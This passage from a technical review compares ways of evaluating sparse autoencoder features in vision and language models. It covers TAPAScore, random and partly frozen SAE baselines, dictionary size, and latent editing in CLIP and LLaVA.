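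The test uses the groups of latents that matched each attribute in the original photographs. For each pair, the group for the added attribute scores 1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays the same. The group for the removed attribute gets a score in the same way. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ are the averages over all pairs, then

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

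TAPA stands for targeted attribute perturbation alignment. Suppose that in 100 image pairs, an edit turns a plain belly into a striped one. The "striped" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = 0.35$. The "plain" group switches off in 30 and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.20$. The TAPAScore is the first value minus the second, or 0.55 out of a possible 2. In synCOCO, where the edits add nothing, the maximum is 1.

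Groups that change a lot regardless of the edit could also produce a high score. Klotz and colleagues therefore counted how often the groups for untouched attributes switched on or off, which happened in 12% of cases in synCOCO and 21% in synCUB. The 21% is high for pictures in which only one attribute should differ, though they call these rates low. Faulty edits may account for some of the changes.

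### The effect of dictionary size

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but followed the edits less well. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's activations for the bird data, the matching score rose up to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the matching score levelled off between about 512 and 1,024 latents, while the TAPAScore rose until about the same point and then declined for three of the four SAE types. Across all the SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated on the bird data. On COCO, they were almost uncorrelated when groups of latents were used and negatively correlated for single latents.

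Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but this advice may not apply to SAEs trained on far more images. On CUB, two types of SAE reconstructed new images less accurately as the dictionary grew, which suggests that there were too few photographs to train a large one. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and for one type of SAE the TAPAScore was highest in the largest dictionaries. The study did not test a dictionary of 32,000 latents.

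### What different baselines randomise

An untrained baseline shows how good a score can be when nothing has been learned. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The matching scores were clearly lower for both baselines, and the TAPAScore was almost zero, but MS hardly differed. Another published score, which measures how well the SAE keeps similar images close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

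*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, reporting a much lower monosemanticity score for random weights. But Wesp and colleagues used a different score from Klotz and colleagues, and they gave random weights to the vision model, BiomedParse, before training SAEs on its activity, whereas Klotz and colleagues put an untrained SAE on a trained CLIP.

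| Study | Vision or language model | SAE | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and colleagues | Trained | Random weights | Whether training the SAE improves the score |
| Wesp and colleagues | Random weights | Trained | Whether training the vision model improves the score |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Trained, with one part random | Whether the SAE has to learn that part |

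Szegedy and colleagues found that even random directions in a trained vision model can have similar top images, so it isn't surprising that an untrained SAE does well on MS when the underlying model is trained. The choice of images may matter too. Every photograph in CUB shows a bird, so even random pairs are fairly alike.

Wesp and colleagues compute their score from labels for 121 organs in CT and MRI slices. For the ten images that activate a latent most strongly, they multiply a measure of how much the sets of visible organs overlap between images by a measure of how few organs appear in total. The score is 1 if all ten images show the same single organ, and 0.5 if they all show the same 11 organs. Only the ten best latents of each SAE count, whereas Klotz and colleagues averaged MS over all latents.

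Across 32 SAEs per model, the results ranged from 0.038 to 0.202 for BiomedParse with random weights, 0.036 to 0.394 for the trained BiomedParse and 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3. The random model is well below DINOv3, but its range overlaps with that of the trained BiomedParse, so the results only partly support Wesp and colleagues' conclusion that the random baseline is well below both trained models. The two versions of BiomedParse are the only pair that differs just in training, since there was no DINOv3 with random weights. Classifiers that used the latents to recognise anatomy separated these two versions better, with an AUC of at most 0.651 for the random model and about 0.82 for the best SAE on the trained one.

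In a further test, a vision-language model was shown a latent's images and had to pick the latent's description from five candidates. It chose correctly for 83 of 100 latents from DINOv3 and 70 of 100 from BiomedParse. Wesp and colleagues left out the random model because it lacked meaningful structure, so the test doesn't show how well its latents would have scored.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which one part kept its random starting weights. Freezing the decoder makes every dictionary item a random direction. Freezing the encoder makes each latent respond to a random mixture of the model's activity, so training can adjust only its threshold and its dictionary item. In a softer version, the decoder can change, but each item must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting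 direction.

All the measurements on real models come from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table shows results for one type of SAE on Gemma. Probing uses a single latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
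|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic descriptions scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with the softly frozen decoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The trained SAE was significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. The softly frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some other learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a similarity close to zero. But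 the gaps on probing are small even when a whole part of the SAE is random; with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

Tests on artificial data showed more clearly that reconstruction is a poor measure of how many true features an SAE finds. Korznikov and colleagues built the data from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth found 43%.

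For vision, the paper only shows images from CLIP, with trained SAEs beside random ones. Some trained latents from two layers look clearer than the random ones, but many from the other two layers are ambiguous. A useful next step would be to compare partly random SAEs numerically on a vision model.

### Changing the feature itself

All these scores leave the model's activity alone. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, argue that an interpretation is only a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and sees what happens. Their method works on single patches:

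1. Run the SAE on a patch's activity $x$ to get the latents and the reconstruction $\hat x$.
2. Record the error, $e = x - \hat x$.
3. Change the chosen latent.
4. Reconstruct the activity from the changed latents.
5. Add the error $e$ back.
6. Compare the model's output with and without the change.

The fifth step matters because no SAE reconstructs activity perfectly. If latent $i$ goes from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, everything else cancels, and the new activity is

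$$x' = x + (a_i' - a_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's dictionary item. Setting a latent from 3 to 0 therefore subtracts $3d_i$ from the patch and changes nothing else. Without this step, the output could change just because the reconstruction had lost something.

Stevens and colleagues report that changing latents for bird markings altered the predicted species in the expected way. When the model labeled every part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without disturbing the other elements. The second result is stronger evidence because it also shows that unrelated answers stay the same.

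Pach and colleagues measured both effects when they edited CLIP's latents inside LLaVA. For each of 100 latents, they took the concept from its top-activating images. They strengthened the latent while LLaVA carried out unrelated requests, such as inventing a holiday, or weakened it while LLaVA described pictures. A language model judged the answers. They compared this with difference in means, which adds or subtracts the average difference in activity between images with and without the concept.

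| Result | SAE latent | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening: concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Strengthening: request still followed | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Strengthening: both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Weakening: concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Weakening: unrelated concept kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Weakening: both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The latents were no better at adding or removing the concept, but they did much less damage to the rest of the answer. Even so, strengthening a latent failed on at least one count more than half of the time. A failure doesn't prove that the grid was misread, because LLaVA's language model may not use that part of CLIP's activity. Joseph and colleagues have also proposed scores for steering CLIP. Klotz and colleagues describe these scores as measuring how strongly a change to a feature alters the model's outputs.

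### Grids, probe tasks and scores compared

| Check | What it needs | What it can refute | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | An image pool and a viewer | A reading that doesn't fit the strongest images | Leaves out weaker activations and missed examples; random directions can look coherent |
| Hand-made probe task | An exact concept and controlled images | The claim that a feature follows that concept in those images | Hidden differences between the classes; lucky latents in a large search |
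| MS | A pool and a second vision model | The claim that a latent's images are alike | Depends on the second model; barely separates trained from untrained SAEs; penalises abstract features |
| TMS | A pool and the SAE | The claim that a latent's images have other latents in common | Depends on sparsity; penalises features that occur in many contexts |
| Sparse probing and matching | Labels for the whole pool | The claim that a few latents identify a labelled concept | Wrong or missing labels; chance matches; things that accompany the concept |
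| TAPAScore | Labels and edited pairs of images | The claim that matched latents follow the concept when little else changes | Faulty edits; poor matches at the start |
| Editing a feature | Access to the model's activity and a measurable output | The claim that a latent affects the output as its reading predicts | Shows the latent's effect, not what activates it |

### When a good score and a convincing grid disagree

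A latent can have a fairly high score even when its grid of top images is confusing. Filus and Pokuciński show two latents from an SAE on DINOv3, both with an MS of about 0.3, well above the 0.07 for random pairs of images. The first latent's top images mix islands and musical instruments. The second's show animals, textures, boats and food, yet its MS is higher. Their TMS values, 0.12 and 0.05 respectively, agree better with what a viewer sees.

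The opposite also happens. Klotz and colleagues show the latent that best matched "sports ball" in one SAE. Its top four images look convincing together because all of them are about tennis, but one has no visible ball. A viewer who already knew that the latent had been matched to "sports ball" might well accept the match. For "orange upperparts", the top four images all show orange birds, but in three the orange is on the underside. The group of latents seems to have captured the colour but not its place on the body.

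A matching score is sometimes low because the labels are wrong. The top images for "striped breast" did show stripes, but the group lost points because CUB's labels were wrong for some of them. A low score is therefore a reason to look at the images before rejecting a latent.

A latent can also detect a specific concept but have a broader effect when changed. Pach and colleagues mention a latent for golden retrievers that could make LLaVA talk about any kind of dog, and suggest that LLaVA may not distinguish breeds as finely as the SAE does. Other latents clearly detected something, but changing them had no visible effect on the answers.

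Finally, a grid can cast doubt on a small hand-made test. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP latent that was active on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then searched DINOv2's 24,576 latents for a similar one and found one that was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest images in ImageNet were lamps. They concluded that it didn't reliably detect Brazil. This is plausible, because a search through so many latents can easily find one that fits a handful of pictures. But ImageNet may also contain few recognisably Brazilian pictures, in which case lamps could come first even if the latent did detect Brazil. Comparing the latent's activations on the lamps and on the Brazilian pictures would help decide between the two explanations.
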